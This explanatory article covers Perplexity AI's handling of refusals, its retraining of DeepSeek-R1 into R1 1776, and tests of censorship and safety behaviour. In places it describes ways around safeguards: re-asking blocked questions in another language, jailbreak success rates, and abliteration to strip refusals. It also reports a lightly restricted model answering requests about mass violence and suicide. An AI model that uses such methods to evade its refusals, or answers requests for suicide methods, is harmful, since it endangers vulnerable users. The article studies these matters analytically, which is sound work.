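# Perplexity AI's approach to model safety, refusals and content policy

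## How Perplexity's products work and what the company says about refusals

Perplexity AI is an American company that sells an answer engine, a product that searches the web and has a language model write a cited answer from what it finds. Aravind Srinivas, a former OpenAI researcher, co-founded the company in 2022 and is its chief executive. The engine's first version came out on December 7, 2022, about a week after ChatGPT, and paired web search with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Perplexity has since built its business mostly on models that other companies trained. It pays for access to some and retrains others that are open-weight, meaning anyone can download, run and change them.

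This makes the company's approach to safety hard to judge from outside. A model or product may refuse to answer because of its training, a filter or a rule, and refusals serve different purposes. Political censorship is common in Chinese models, which often evade questions on subjects the Chinese government restricts or reply with official talking points. Most commercial models also have safety refusals, meaning they decline to help with things like violence or self-harm. A developer can remove political censorship from a model and keep its safety refusals. A company can also leave safety work to its upstream provider, the firm that trained the model its product runs on.

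Perplexity's CEO, Aravind Srinivas, has argued for answering more questions and refusing fewer. In 2025 the company released R1 1776, a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. According to DeepLearning.AI's article *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, Perplexity had retrained the model to answer questions on politically sensitive topics.

### From a question to a cited answer

When someone asks whether ibuprofen is safe with blood-pressure tablets, Perplexity first looks for relevant web pages. It runs its own crawler and index, and it ranks pages by several signals, including how well the words match, the site's authority and how recent the page is. Software then extracts the relevant paragraphs and passes them to a language model with the question and an instruction to write a concise answer with a footnote to every sentence. Srinivas described this process in June 2024, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's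 *Transcript for Aravind Srinivas*.

Engineers call the general method retrieval-augmented generation. Perplexity adds a stricter rule that the model should use only the retrieved text and, if that text is insufficient, reply that it lacks the sources for a good answer. Srinivas admitted that the rule is not foolproof, since a model can misread a paragraph and an index can become outdated. The idea came partly from academic habit and partly from an early employee's question about health insurance. The founders added GPT-3.5 to their office chat to help, and it gave wrong answers that they could not check.

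When Perplexity replies that there are not enough sources, users may think it has refused the question, when in fact its search has failed. Because its material comes from open web pages, any harmful text in an answer was also, in principle, already findable. Srinivas relies on this point when he argues for answering more questions.

The model that writes an answer depends on the user's plan and settings. In "Best" mode Perplexity picks one automatically, while subscribers can choose for themselves. In June 2026 the choices included OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Perplexity's own Sonar, according to Perplexity's *What advanced AI models are included in my subscription?*. The list changes quickly, and in August 2025 it had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, several Claude 4 models and xAI's Grok 4, according to LatestLY's *Perplexity CEO Aravind Srinivas Announces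 List of AI Models* (2025). In January 2025 Gomez, in *What is Perplexity’s default language model*, described a default model, tuned for quick searches, that free and paying users shared, while only paying users could choose the OpenAI and Anthropic models. Besides answering customers' questions with its suppliers' models, Perplexity uses an OpenAI model to write and monitor its software, according to OpenAI's *Perplexity trusts GPT-6 Astra with end-to-end systems*, from September 2026.

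Sonar is based on Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model that Meta released in July 2024. Either that base model was nearly two years old by June 2026 or the help page was out of date. Perplexity post-trains the model, which means training it further to change how it behaves. Srinivas said an earlier Sonar was post-trained to summarise, cite sources, keep track of context and handle longer texts. He didn't list refusals, but developers generally teach those in post-training too. He also told the Lex Fridman Podcast that models are hard to keep "controllable and well-behaved" without training on human feedback, which is one part of post-training. A company that post-trains another company's model can therefore keep, weaken or add to its refusals, whether or not it means to.

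Srinivas has given a business reason for working this way. In a Stanford interview that McDowell (2025) published, he said that companies that train their own leading models must be able to lose billions of dollars a year, which Perplexity neither could nor wanted to do. When Fridman asked whether he hoped Sonar would become the dominant model in the product, Srinivas answered, "We don't care," and said that users want a good answer and don't care who trained the model behind it.

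That is surely right for most questions, but it is less clear for dangerous ones, because models from different companies refuse at different points. A user who switches from Claude to Sonar may get different safety behaviour as well as a different prose style. Srinivas also said that no model's idiosyncrasies should affect the product. Refusal behaviour is one such idiosyncrasy, and Perplexity would need its own safety measures to make it consistent across models.

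### Four places where a refusal can arise

The earliest step that can block a question is a query filter. Before any model writes an answer, a classifier (a small program that sorts questions into types) can detect and stop a forbidden question. Perplexity controls this filter and can apply the same one whichever model the user has chosen.

The product's instructions come next. These are the standing text that a company sends to the model along with each question. One such instruction tells the model to cite every sentence, and an instruction to avoid a topic or treat it in a certain way would look the same from outside. Users do not normally see this text, so they may guess at what it says. 404 Media's *A Question About Disputed South China Sea* describes how a software developer, Adam Finlayson, asked Perplexity about strategic interests in the South China Sea. He got an answer followed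 by thousands of words of repetitive dialogue in which a "human" and an "AI" congratulated each other on the importance of free navigation. Finlayson suspected that Perplexity or one of its suppliers was adding hidden text to steer sensitive answers. He also suggested that the dialogue was leaked training data, which would mean that the cause was in the model instead. The company called it a one-off bug. The dialogue is weak evidence of hidden instructions, since language models that fail to stop at the end of an answer often continue by writing both sides of a conversation.

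The third place a refusal can come from is the model's own training. GPT, Claude and Gemini models were trained by their developers to refuse some requests, and Perplexity cannot retrain them as it can Llama or DeepSeek-R1. It can only choose a different model or change the instructions it gives the model.

Finally, the usage rules are the written terms on what customers may do. They give the company grounds to refuse service or close an account, but they don't block anything by themselves. Upstream providers can also impose their own rules by contract.

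When Perplexity declines to answer, an outsider usually cannot tell from the refusal alone which of these was responsible. The cause is also usually unclear when Perplexity gives an answer that a tester thinks it should have withheld, because the supplier's training may have failed or Perplexity may have had no filter in place.

### What Srinivas has said since 2023

Srinivas gave his fullest and earliest account of refusals in March 2023, when Perplexity had about ten employees, in The Cognitive Revolution's *In Search of Truth w/ Aravind Srinivas of Perplexity AI*. The host, Nathan Labenz, had done some red teaming, which means attacking a product to find its faults. He asked Srinivas whether Perplexity should answer users who ask how to make methamphetamine, a question red teamers like to try.

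Srinivas responded to the methamphetamine question by asking whether someone who wants to build the world's trusted information service should answer it. He said the job is to give the answer, not to think about whether the truth is hard to take. He then qualified this, saying, "Should we avoid telling the truth? Maybe." He added that people had asked Perplexity how to kill themselves and that the company did not allow those queries. He did not say how Perplexity should handle the methamphetamine question.

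He acknowledged that users can get around such blocks by asking again in another language or, if the company covers that language, in a third or a mixture of two. He concluded that a company should focus on stopping the most obvious misuse. He considered it more or less acceptable if someone who sets out to break the product succeeds, and said the company can fix such failures over time.

Srinivas said Perplexity's methods included query classifiers, citations, a set of test queries that the company wanted to be sure of getting right, and safety filters built in-house. He said Perplexity had some of those filters before Microsoft did, and that Microsoft's Azure OpenAI team had complimented the company on them. He gave no figures for how often they worked. He also said that OpenAI "already does a lot of good work here", and he hoped for common standards and filters that companies could borrow,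 so that nobody had to build everything alone. When Labenz raised the prospect of a neutral standards body, Srinivas readily agreed, saying that a company that works only on something important will probably do it better than one that gives it part of its time. His reasoning supports handing over some safety work, though when he gave it in 2023 he also described filters that Perplexity ran itself.

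A year later the emphasis had changed a good deal. The Logan Bartlett Show's *How Aravind Srinivas (CEO, Perplexity) is Disrupting Google Search with AI* (2024) came out on March 29, 2024. The accompanying memo, The Logan Bartlett Show's *Perplexity CEO*, has a passage headed "Why censoring AI responses is a bad idea". According to the memo, Srinivas supports direct answers to sensitive questions, such as how to harm yourself or others. In this view, disclaimers matter and the AI should help guide people towards wise choices, but access to knowledge should be unrestricted. The memo gives three reasons: motivated people will find the information anyway, so refusing is virtue signalling; the person asking may have a good use for it; and Perplexity's users tend to avoid such questions because the product is scholarly.

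On self-harm, this conflicts with what he said in 2023. It is hard to judge how sharply, because the memo is the show's paraphrase and a "direct answer" about self-harm could be anything from an explanation of the dangers to a method. The memo also describes only what he favours, so it is not evidence that Perplexity had removed its suicide filter, which only tests of the product could show. Still, his reasoning seems to have changed. In both years he observed that determined people get past restrictions, but he concluded in 2023 that guardrails should be aimed at everyone else and in 2024, if the memo is fair to him, that they had little point.

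In June 2024 Srinivas made a different argument, about open-weight models. He agreed with a view Fridman had brought up from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, that openness is the way to make AI safe. Srinivas said that if something is dangerous, you should want more people looking at it, because they will find ways to misuse it sooner and "build the right guardrails against it too". He added that people would not have discovered how to jailbreak models, or get around their guardrails, if some of the models had not been open.

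That last claim goes too far, since people were breaking closed products from the start, and Srinivas had said in 2023 that anyone's hidden prompt can be attacked. Fridman made the more serious objection that some of the people looking mean harm. But even if Srinivas is right about openness, his argument doesn't support refusing less, because he assumes that guardrails are worth building and offers a way to build better ones.

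Later statements are less detailed. In a November 2025 talk, which the Polsky Center (2025) at the University of Chicago wrote up, Srinivas put accuracy before everything else. But accuracy does not settle when to refuse, because correct instructions for making a poison can be more dangerous than wrong ones. In April 2026, Perplexity's support page for its paid plan still advertised an in-house model for its concise and "less restrictive responses to any query". The page calls that model "Experimental", but Srinivas was already calling the in-house model Sonar in June 2024, so the wording may be years old even though the text around it names GPT-5.2. The page does not explain what the restrictions were, and a customer could take the phrase to mean fewer political evasions, fewer safety refusals or just less hedging.

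### Will motivated people find it anyway?

This argument is stronger for an answer engine than for an ordinary chatbot. If Perplexity follows its rule of writing only from retrieved pages, every dangerous fact in an answer is already on a page that a search engine can find, so a refusal doesn't keep it secret. Refusals also withhold information from people with good reasons to ask about poisons, such as worried parents, nurses and crime writers.

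The argument leaves out effort, and Srinivas's own sales pitch weakens his case. In the autumn of 2023, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Gunning for Google with Perplexity CEO Aravind Srinivas*, he said that work that once took hours now takes a few minutes, and that someone who knows nothing about a topic can work it out without an expert. His example was health insurance. If the product does that for insurance, it presumably does much the same for a topic where the obstacles were the hours required and the lack of an expert.

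Besides locating pages, an answer engine picks the useful paragraph out of a poor set of results, a strength that Srinivas pointed out to Fridman, and combines it with paragraphs from elsewhere. Each piece may be public even if the assembled procedure is not, or not in a form that a beginner could follow. Combining them adds almost nothing for a fact that appears in the first search result, but it could add a lot for a procedure scattered over a dozen technical pages.

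The word "motivated" matters most, and it fits self-harm worst. It suggests someone with a settled aim who will keep looking. A person in a suicidal crisis may not have a settled aim, and the impulse may pass before a slower search finds anything. In the first interview, Labenz had told Srinivas that no company should want to be responsible for the information somebody uses to kill themselves. He thought it very easy to censor too much, but he also thought it wrong to oppose all censorship. A disclaimer is a weak substitute for a refusal in these cases because it leaves the method on the screen.

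Political censorship looks quite different, because a model that repeats a government's line on a massacre protects nobody from harm, and readers are better off with a straight answer. Srinivas's remark about truths that are hard to take applies well to censorship but poorly to requests for a suicide method, where the objection to answering has nothing to do with whether the answer is true.

The claim that Perplexity's users are too scholarly to ask harmful questions conflicts with what Srinivas had already said in 2023, that some of them had asked how to kill themselves. He also told his Stanford audience that he wanted the product to be a reliable answer machine for everybody. The closer the company gets to that goal, the less it can rely on its users being scholarly.

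## Tests of the models Perplexity retrained to refuse less

### The 2023 chat models

Perplexity offered models that refused very little well before DeepSeek-R1 existed. In autumn 2023 it put two chat models on Perplexity Labs, its public test site. It built pplx-7b on Mistral AI's Mistral 7B and pplx-70b on Meta's Llama 2 70B. In a social media post, the company said its models worked "without imposing moral judgments or limitations".

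Marc Watkins tried pplx-70b just after its release and described the results in *Perplexity's New Uncensored Model*. He sent it requests involving mass violence, suicide, propaganda, conspiracy theories, sexism and sex, and found very few limits. He thought Perplexity might have trained the model to hold back on racism, but acknowledged that his prompts might not have been extreme enough. The test was informal, run by one person and without a second model for comparison, but most commercial chatbots at the time declined blunt requests of this kind.

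The suicide filter that Srinivas had described that March was for the answer engine and may not have covered Labs. If it didn't, Perplexity was offering a model on Labs that rarely refused requests, without the filter it relied on for its main product.

Perplexity may have gotten this result without removing any safety training. Meta released Llama 2 both as a base model and as a chat version with extensive safety training. A company that starts from the base model and adds no safety training gets a permissive model.

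Watkins called pplx-70b open source, but he describes a website where anyone could use the model without logging in. His post does not show that Perplexity also published the model's weights, or parameters.

### How Perplexity made R1 1776

Perplexity released R1 1776 in February 2025 with the narrower aim of fixing how DeepSeek-R1 handled censored topics. DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, which means it writes out its working before it answers. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, it came close to OpenAI's leading reasoning models at a much lower cost, and its main limitation was its handling of censored topics. Perplexity named the retrained model after the year of the American Declaration of Independence.

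*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) distinguishes R1's weights from DeepSeek's official app, where filters on the company's servers interrupt or overwrite replies about subjects like the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Some of what users took for the model's censorship came from these filters, which don't affect downloaded copies. The weights also contain censorship from post-training, which Perplexity had to remove.

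In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored. The model skipped its reasoning and produced a stock passage favourable to China in 97.3% of cases, and declined outright in only 2.7%. A test that counted only refusals would have missed nearly all of the censorship.

According to Naseh and colleagues, Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics, gathered 40,000 prompts about them in several languages and retrained R1 on this material. Retraining of this kind pairs questions that the model previously suppressed with factual answers, and adjusts the model's parameters to make similar answers more likely. The developer hopes that the model will also answer questions outside the training set.

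Perplexity tested the retrained model on more than 1,000 examples in several languages. Human annotators and language models estimated how likely it was to evade a question or give an overly sanitised reply. Perplexity describes this test in the model card (the model's documentation page), *R1 1776*, and reports there that the retrained model did as well as R1 on tests of mathematics and reasoning.

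The clearest figures are for a smaller version with about 70 billion parameters, compared with the full model's 671 billion. DeepSeek had made its own 70B model by distillation, training a Llama model to imitate R1. Perplexity's model card for its counterpart, *R1 1776 Distill Llama 70B*, lists a "China Censorship" score of 80.53 for DeepSeek's model and 0.2 for Perplexity's. The two models' scores differed by no more than 0.3 points on each of five public tests of mathematics, knowledge and reading.

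Neither card includes a test of safety refusals. Perplexity calls the model "unbiased, accurate, and factual", but its censorship test measured whether the model evaded sensitive questions, not whether its answers were true.

### No censorship, but more errors

Naseh and colleagues ran a larger test. They took 96 categories of sensitive subjects from an archive of articles deleted from the Chinese internet, then found matching questions on Reddit and Twitter and had GPT-4o write more. They discarded every prompt that any of three other models flagged as unsafe, and kept only the remaining prompts that R1 censored.

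They sent all 10,030 prompts to R1 1776 through Perplexity's API and found no stock passages or refusals in the responses. This is good evidence that the retraining worked in English, because the set was about ten times the size of Perplexity's own and contained only prompts the original model had failed.

The same researchers then compared the accuracy of the two models on 600 of the prompts, after making the original R1 answer them. GPT-4.1 and o3, both OpenAI models, read each pair of answers and chose the more accurate one:

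| Judge | Chose R1 1776 | Chose the original R1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 41.83% | 58.17% |
| o3 | 37.5% | 62.5% |

These percentages measure how often R1 1776 won, not how often it was accurate, so they don't mean that it was wrong more often than not. A model could lose most of these contests while getting nearly everything right, if the other model made slightly fewer mistakes.

The gap is too wide to attribute to chance with 600 prompts, though it depends on the judges being reliable. In one example, R1 1776 called the Chinese dissident Qin Yongmin a student leader in the 1989 protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a manifesto for democratic reform. GPT-4.1 judged both statements false and preferred the original model's answer.

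Naseh and colleagues suggest that post-training may have made the model less factual. That seems plausible, since a model trained to always answer fully on a subject will do so even where it knows little. Checking answers against search results might catch some of these errors, but R1 1776 did not use Perplexity's search system, according to the reseller BazaarLink's listing *R1 1776*. Developers who used the model through the API therefore did not get the answer engine's sources.

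The researchers also used GPT-4.1 to judge whether the original R1's or R1 1776's answers were closer to those of o3-mini-high, another OpenAI model, which they treated as relatively unbiased. GPT-4.1 rated the original R1 as closer 69.83% of the time. The researchers take this as a sign that R1 1776 may still be biased, but it is weaker evidence than the accuracy test because answers could differ from those of one American company's model for many reasons besides bias.

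### Compression brought the censorship back

While R1 1776 was on sale, some of Perplexity's customers got a censored version of it. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that searches for subjects a model refuses to discuss. The program gets the model to list subjects it avoids and uses each one to find more. It then makes six requests about each subject and counts the subject as refused if the model declines at least half of them. This method can find refusals that a fixed list of questions might miss.

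They ran it on two versions of Perplexity's 70B model. The original stores each parameter in 16 bits. The other was compressed by quantization, which rounds the parameters so that each takes fewer bits, in this case eight. That cuts the memory needed for the parameters from about 141 gigabytes to about 71, which makes the model cheaper to run. Engineers generally expect quantization to change a model's behaviour little.

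The 8-bit model refused ten groups of topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, including Taiwan, human rights and censorship itself, while the 16-bit model refused none. The researchers saw the same difference in English and Chinese. When they asked about Tiananmen Square in 1989, the 16-bit model described the protests, but the 8-bit model skipped its reasoning and apologised in the same words as DeepSeek's R1.

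Perplexity had tested the uncompressed model during development, but a Perplexity engineer confirmed to Rager and colleagues that the company's API was running the compressed one. The problem was fixed by April 8, 2025, though the researchers do not describe how. Perplexity's low censorship score therefore did not apply to the model API customers were using before then.

The researchers did not establish why rounding had this effect. One possible explanation is that retraining changed many parameters only slightly, and compression undid those changes. For example, if retraining moves a parameter from 0.500 to 0.503, rounding to the nearest hundredth returns it to 0.50. If this happens to enough parameters, the old behaviour can return. The return of DeepSeek's own wording is consistent with this explanation, since it suggests that retraining had suppressed the censorship without removing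 it.

The timing may also explain a poor result in Chinese. BusinessGhana's *AI's answers on China differ depending on the language, analysis finds* reports that a developer who posts as xlr8harder gave several models 50 politically sensitive requests in different languages. R1 1776 refused "a high number" of those in Chinese. The test took place a few weeks after the model's release, so probably before the fix, and xlr8harder may have been using the compressed version. xlr8harder's own explanation was that the models had failed to generalise from one language to another, and both explanations could be true. Naseh and colleagues got a clean result but tested R1 1776 only in English, and the 16-bit result in Chinese comes from the smaller model, so neither result settles the matter.

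It is also unclear how much the 70B model censored before Perplexity retrained it. Perplexity scored DeepSeek's version at 80.53, and Rager and colleagues found that it refused every group of party-sensitive topics they list. But Naseh and colleagues found censorship in only 0.15% of its replies to their 10,030 prompts. Part of the difference may come from the definitions, since Perplexity counted overly sanitised answers as well as evasions. The prompts also differed, and Naseh and colleagues had chosen theirs because the full-size R1 censored them. Because the results are so far apart, Perplexity's score is better read as a result on its own test than as the share of ordinary users' political questions that the model would have censored.

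Perplexity's fix applied to its own servers and could not change copies that other people had made. The Hugging Face page for the 70B model listed 18 quantized versions in March 2025, and the page for the full-size R1 1776 listed 12 by that November. People compress models in different ways, so some of these versions may answer freely and others may not, and users would need to test the particular file they use.

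The full-size weights were still downloadable in November 2025, when their page showed about 57,000 downloads in the previous month. Hosted access has become harder to find. BazaarLink retired the model on May 1, 2026. OpenRouter, another reseller, still had a page for *R1 1776* that June, but a listing does not guarantee that anyone is running the model. It is unclear whether Perplexity itself still offers it.

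### What happened to the safety refusals

DeepSeek's own research helps show how much safety Perplexity could have inherited. A safety report in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a risk-control system that runs outside the model. Software compares each user's message with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation to another model, DeepSeek-V3, with eleven safety standards and an instruction to check the reply against them. The system can then withdraw the reply.

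DeepSeek tested R1 with and without this system on 1,120 questions about discrimination, crime, physical and other harm, and ethics, half in Chinese and half in English. It then added jailbreaks to test how well each system resisted them. GPT-4o judged the answers.

| System | Unsafe answers | Refusals | Unsafe answers under jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 25.2% | 5.6% | 85.9% |
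| DeepSeek-R1 with risk control | 8.5% | 27.3% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 17.6% | 8.1% | 36.4% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 22.0% | 17.1% | 30.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 3.6% | 26.2% |

Without its risk control, R1 was only slightly worse than GPT-4o on plain questions, but it had very little resistance to jailbreaks. The results for GPT-4o and Claude include any outside filters that their makers run, so the fairest comparison for them is R1 with its risk control. DeepSeek was testing its own product, but it had little reason to exaggerate how weak the model was without that control. Independent tests in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) also found safety weaknesses. R1 answered a substantial share of unsafe prompts harmfully, and there was some evidence that it was much less safe than DeepSeek-V3.

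On HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, R1's safety score was 89.3 with risk control and 35.0 without it. R1 without risk control is less dangerous than that gap suggests, because DeepSeek found that it did especially badly on copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics.

A downloaded copy of R1 does not include the risk-control system, so a company running it cannot rely on DeepSeek for that protection. One of the eleven standards requires replies to comply with local policies, laws and regulations, and DeepSeek's app also filters political subjects. Moving R1 to an American server therefore removes some safety protections and some political censorship before any retraining starts.

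DeepSeek advises companies that run R1 to add a similar system. The report containing that advice uses data from April 2025, so it came out after Perplexity released R1 1776. Perplexity may have added its own filters to the API, but the model cards do not mention any.

The published tests do not show whether the retraining also weakened the refusals left in the weights. Perplexity's model cards have no figures on this, and Naseh and colleagues removed unsafe prompts before testing. A table by Rager and colleagues, which lists the subjects each 70B model refused, comes closest to measuring it. Of 21 categories covering harmful requests and professional advice, DeepSeek's model refused all and Perplexity's refused 17, including weapons, self-harm and violence. Perplexity's model answered on drugs, academic dishonesty, workplace issues and environmental destruction, as did Meta's Llama 3.3 and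 Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

That is mildly reassuring, but the table covers only the compressed version of Perplexity's model, in which political censorship had come back. If rounding undid part of the retraining, it could also have restored safety refusals, so the uncompressed model might refuse fewer of the 21.

There is reason to expect that retraining R1 to answer political questions would weaken its safety protections somewhat. DeepSeek warns that further training of a public model can compromise its built-in protections. R1's political refusals also resemble safety refusals, including an apology that describes the model as "helpful and harmless". Training R1 not to give that apology when asked about Tiananmen could make it less likely to give it in response to other requests, including harmful ones.

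Naseh and colleagues found that training a model to censor one topic can change how it handles others, though they were adding censorship and not removing it. They added 30 censored examples about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 ordinary training examples and trained a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba on them. The model then censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan and became more likely to censor other subjects sensitive in China. It still answered science questions but skipped its reasoning more often. It is therefore unsafe to assume that Perplexity's retraining affected only politics.

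Whether the retraining weakened safety refusals depends largely on which prompts Perplexity used. Before building their own set, Naseh and colleagues examined an existing collection of 1,156 prompts on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. OpenAI's o3-mini-high declined about 83% of them, and the researchers found that many were harmful requests in a Chinese political setting. Training a model to answer everything in such a collection would remove safety refusals along with political censorship. Filtering out the harmful requests first, as Naseh and colleagues did, would make that risk much smaller. The model cards do not show whether Perplexity filtered harmful requests from its 40,000 prompts.

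Anyone with enough computing power to run R1 and R1 1776 could measure the effect fairly easily by giving both models the same harmful requests, uncompressed and without outside filters, and comparing the answers. Plain requests would be the most informative, because R1 alone already gave unsafe answers to 85.9% of the jailbreak prompts, which leaves little room for R1 1776 to do worse.

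## Usage policies, reliance on suppliers and the absence of a frontier safety framework

### Perplexity's rules for users

*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) compared the usage policies of 30 AI developers. Perplexity put its restrictions in its general terms of service, while Google had a separate document covering all its models. Like Anthropic and Adobe, Perplexity barred customers from using its models' output to train other models.

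The technology site Geeky Gadgets reports that Perplexity's terms limit the product to personal, non-commercial use and forbid bots and scrapers. The reported terms also require people who publish its output to credit Perplexity, and they do not guarantee the accuracy of professional advice. Perplexity almost certainly has other terms, since it also sells access to developers whose programs send questions automatically.

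The rules in these two accounts mostly protect Perplexity's business and limit its liability. They don't specify which harmful uses the company forbids, what it requires of developers or how it enforces its rules. Other AI companies often don't disclose their enforcement either. In a 2023 Stanford survey that Klyman cites, only three of ten leading AI developers disclosed how they enforced their policies.

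Perplexity's terms allow users aged 13 and over and require parental consent for minors, according to *Perplexity* (2026), a risk assessment by Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews technology for families. The nonprofit found no published policy on safeguards for users under 18. Perplexity's mobile app asks for the user's age, but people can use its website without an account.

A usage policy sets rules for users, while what Klyman calls a model behavior policy limits what the model will answer. Developers put the latter into effect through training or filters. They often train their models to refuse what their usage policies forbid, but either policy can exist without the other. Many developers train a model to be polite without forbidding customers to ask for something rude, and a company can forbid customers to ask for a drug recipe but still run a model that supplies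 one.

The threat of losing an account does little to deter people who use Perplexity's website without one. Written rules may still help, since most people are not trying to cause harm and may follow a clear rule even if nobody enforces it. Klyman notes that stricter enforcement may require close monitoring of users and lead to more refusals of harmless requests.

### Suppliers' rules

Srinivas said in 2023 that OpenAI already did a lot of good safety work, and Perplexity benefits from such work when it uses a supplier's model. It must also accept the supplier's rules. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms. The policy applies to developers who use Claude and to the end users of their products, so a Perplexity subscriber who selects Claude must follow both companies' rules.

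Anthropic's policy forbids people from using Claude to find suicide methods, design weapons or produce illegal drugs. The company monitors for violations and runs safeguards that can block an answer as the model produces it. It can also warn customers and slow or end their access.

Some of the requirements would be awkward for an answer engine. A qualified person must review Claude's advice on an individual's medical treatment before that individual receives it. General information is exempt, so Perplexity could use Claude to explain how ibuprofen interacts with blood-pressure tablets, but telling a particular user to stop taking a tablet would require a reviewer. Common Sense Media describes a Health mode in Perplexity that lets users connect personal health data for tailored answers. If Claude writes any of those answers, some could fall under the review rule. Outsiders can't easily check,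 because Perplexity doesn't disclose which model wrote an answer when Perplexity, rather than the user, chooses the model.

Anthropic also sets extra guidelines for products that serve minors, and Perplexity's terms allow minors to use its product. But the published policy may not be the whole agreement. Klyman points out that developers often negotiate custom contracts with business partners, and that it is unclear how far these change the public rules.

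OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have different usage policies. When Klyman compared them in April 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic explicitly prohibited political campaigning and weapons-related content, while Google did not explicitly prohibit either. A request for a campaign speech could therefore have broken the rules for one model available on Perplexity but not another. These rules can also change when a supplier rewrites its policy. Anthropic's November 2026 policy forbids deceptive election material and voter suppression but no longer has a general ban on campaigning.

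A company that retrains an open-weight model can remove refusals the supplier built into it, but may still be bound by the supplier's licence. Meta's licence for its Llama models includes usage restrictions covering weapons and eating disorders, among other subjects, and these also apply to Sonar, which Perplexity built on Llama. To enforce them, Meta would have to learn of a violation and then pursue it, probably in court.

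### The same question sent to two models

A subscriber could select Claude, ask how to make methamphetamine, and then send the same question to Sonar. Nathan Labenz put this question to Srinivas in 2023.

| | Claude | Sonar |
|---|---|---|
| Who trained the refusal? | Anthropic | Perplexity, perhaps building on Meta's training |
| Who can filter the question or answer? | Perplexity and Anthropic | Perplexity |
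| Who can close the subscriber's account? | Perplexity | Perplexity |
| Who can cut off Perplexity's access to the model? | Anthropic | Meta can end the licence but cannot disable the copy |

Perplexity may block a subscriber's question to Claude before it reaches Anthropic. If it doesn't, Claude may refuse to answer because of its training, or Anthropic's own safeguards may block the answer. Those last two checks would apply even if Perplexity ran no filters.

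Sonar has fewer protections. Its refusals depend on which version of Llama Perplexity started from and on Perplexity's own post-training. If the model answers, only a Perplexity filter can stop the reply. A subscriber whose request Claude refuses can choose Sonar from the same menu, so Anthropic's safety work does not protect Perplexity as a whole against misuse.

Anthropic could suspend Perplexity's access if its users kept breaking Anthropic's rules, which gives Perplexity a commercial reason to enforce those rules. Governments can also act through the supplier. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Neither Meta nor a government can withdraw a model that quickly once it has been downloaded.

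Perplexity became a supplier itself when it released the weights of R1 1776 under the MIT licence, which has no restrictions on harmful uses. People who download the weights don't have to accept Perplexity's terms of service. Perplexity can't filter their questions or cut off their access, so the only protection it can provide is whatever refusals it left in the model.

### What a frontier safety framework contains

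Usage policies deal with what customers do. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published plan for testing its models for severe risks and responding to any it finds. These frameworks usually cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) breaks these plans into parts. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The first part sets capability thresholds, which define how capable a model must be before it needs stronger protection. One of OpenAI's thresholds is the ability to give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. The plan then describes the evaluations that test whether a model has reached a threshold, and when the developer will run them. Testers should try to draw out everything the model can do, since a weak test could miss a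 dangerous ability.

If a model reaches the threshold, the developer adds safeguards against theft of the model's weights and misuse by customers. The plan may also require the developer to stop releasing, or even developing, a model if its safeguards are not good enough.

Twelve companies had published frontier safety frameworks by December 2025. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the frameworks, conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. Perplexity was not among the twelve companies, and no framework from it was publicly known by December 2026.

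### Voluntary commitments

All twelve companies had promised to publish a framework. Sixteen companies made that promise at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. Nvidia, Magic AI, MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025, as MLex (2025) reported. Perplexity is not among the twenty, so its lack of a framework does not break the promise. Some signatories have broken it. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not yet published a framework, including Mistral AI.

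Perplexity is also not a signatory to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta and DeepSeek, whose open models Perplexity has retrained, had not signed the full code.

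The Paris Call of November 2026 is closer to Perplexity's own work. In its text, published as the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers acknowledge the risk of removing safeguards from models. The text mentions abliteration, which removes a model's refusals by finding and suppressing the pattern of internal activity that produces them. It also calls for preserving the benefits of open-weight models.

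Perplexity used ordinary retraining to remove political censorship from R1 1776, and few of the signatories would call that censorship a safeguard. The clause would matter if the retraining had also weakened safety refusals, but Perplexity's published tests did not measure this. The Dutch government lists nine companies as signatories, and *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds a tenth, Sakana AI. Both lists include Hugging Face, which hosts R1 1776, but not Perplexity, which may have declined to sign or may not have been invited.

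The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index grades nine developers, and Perplexity is not among them. The same report describes a debate about slowing AI development. Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of a slowdown or pause, provided that competitors did the same under terms everyone could verify, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. Perplexity and Srinivas have no known public position on the question. A pause would affect the company mainly by delaying the new models it could rent from suppliers.

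### Whether the law requires a framework

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires a "large frontier developer" to write, publish and follow a framework, according to the text METR quotes. The law defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

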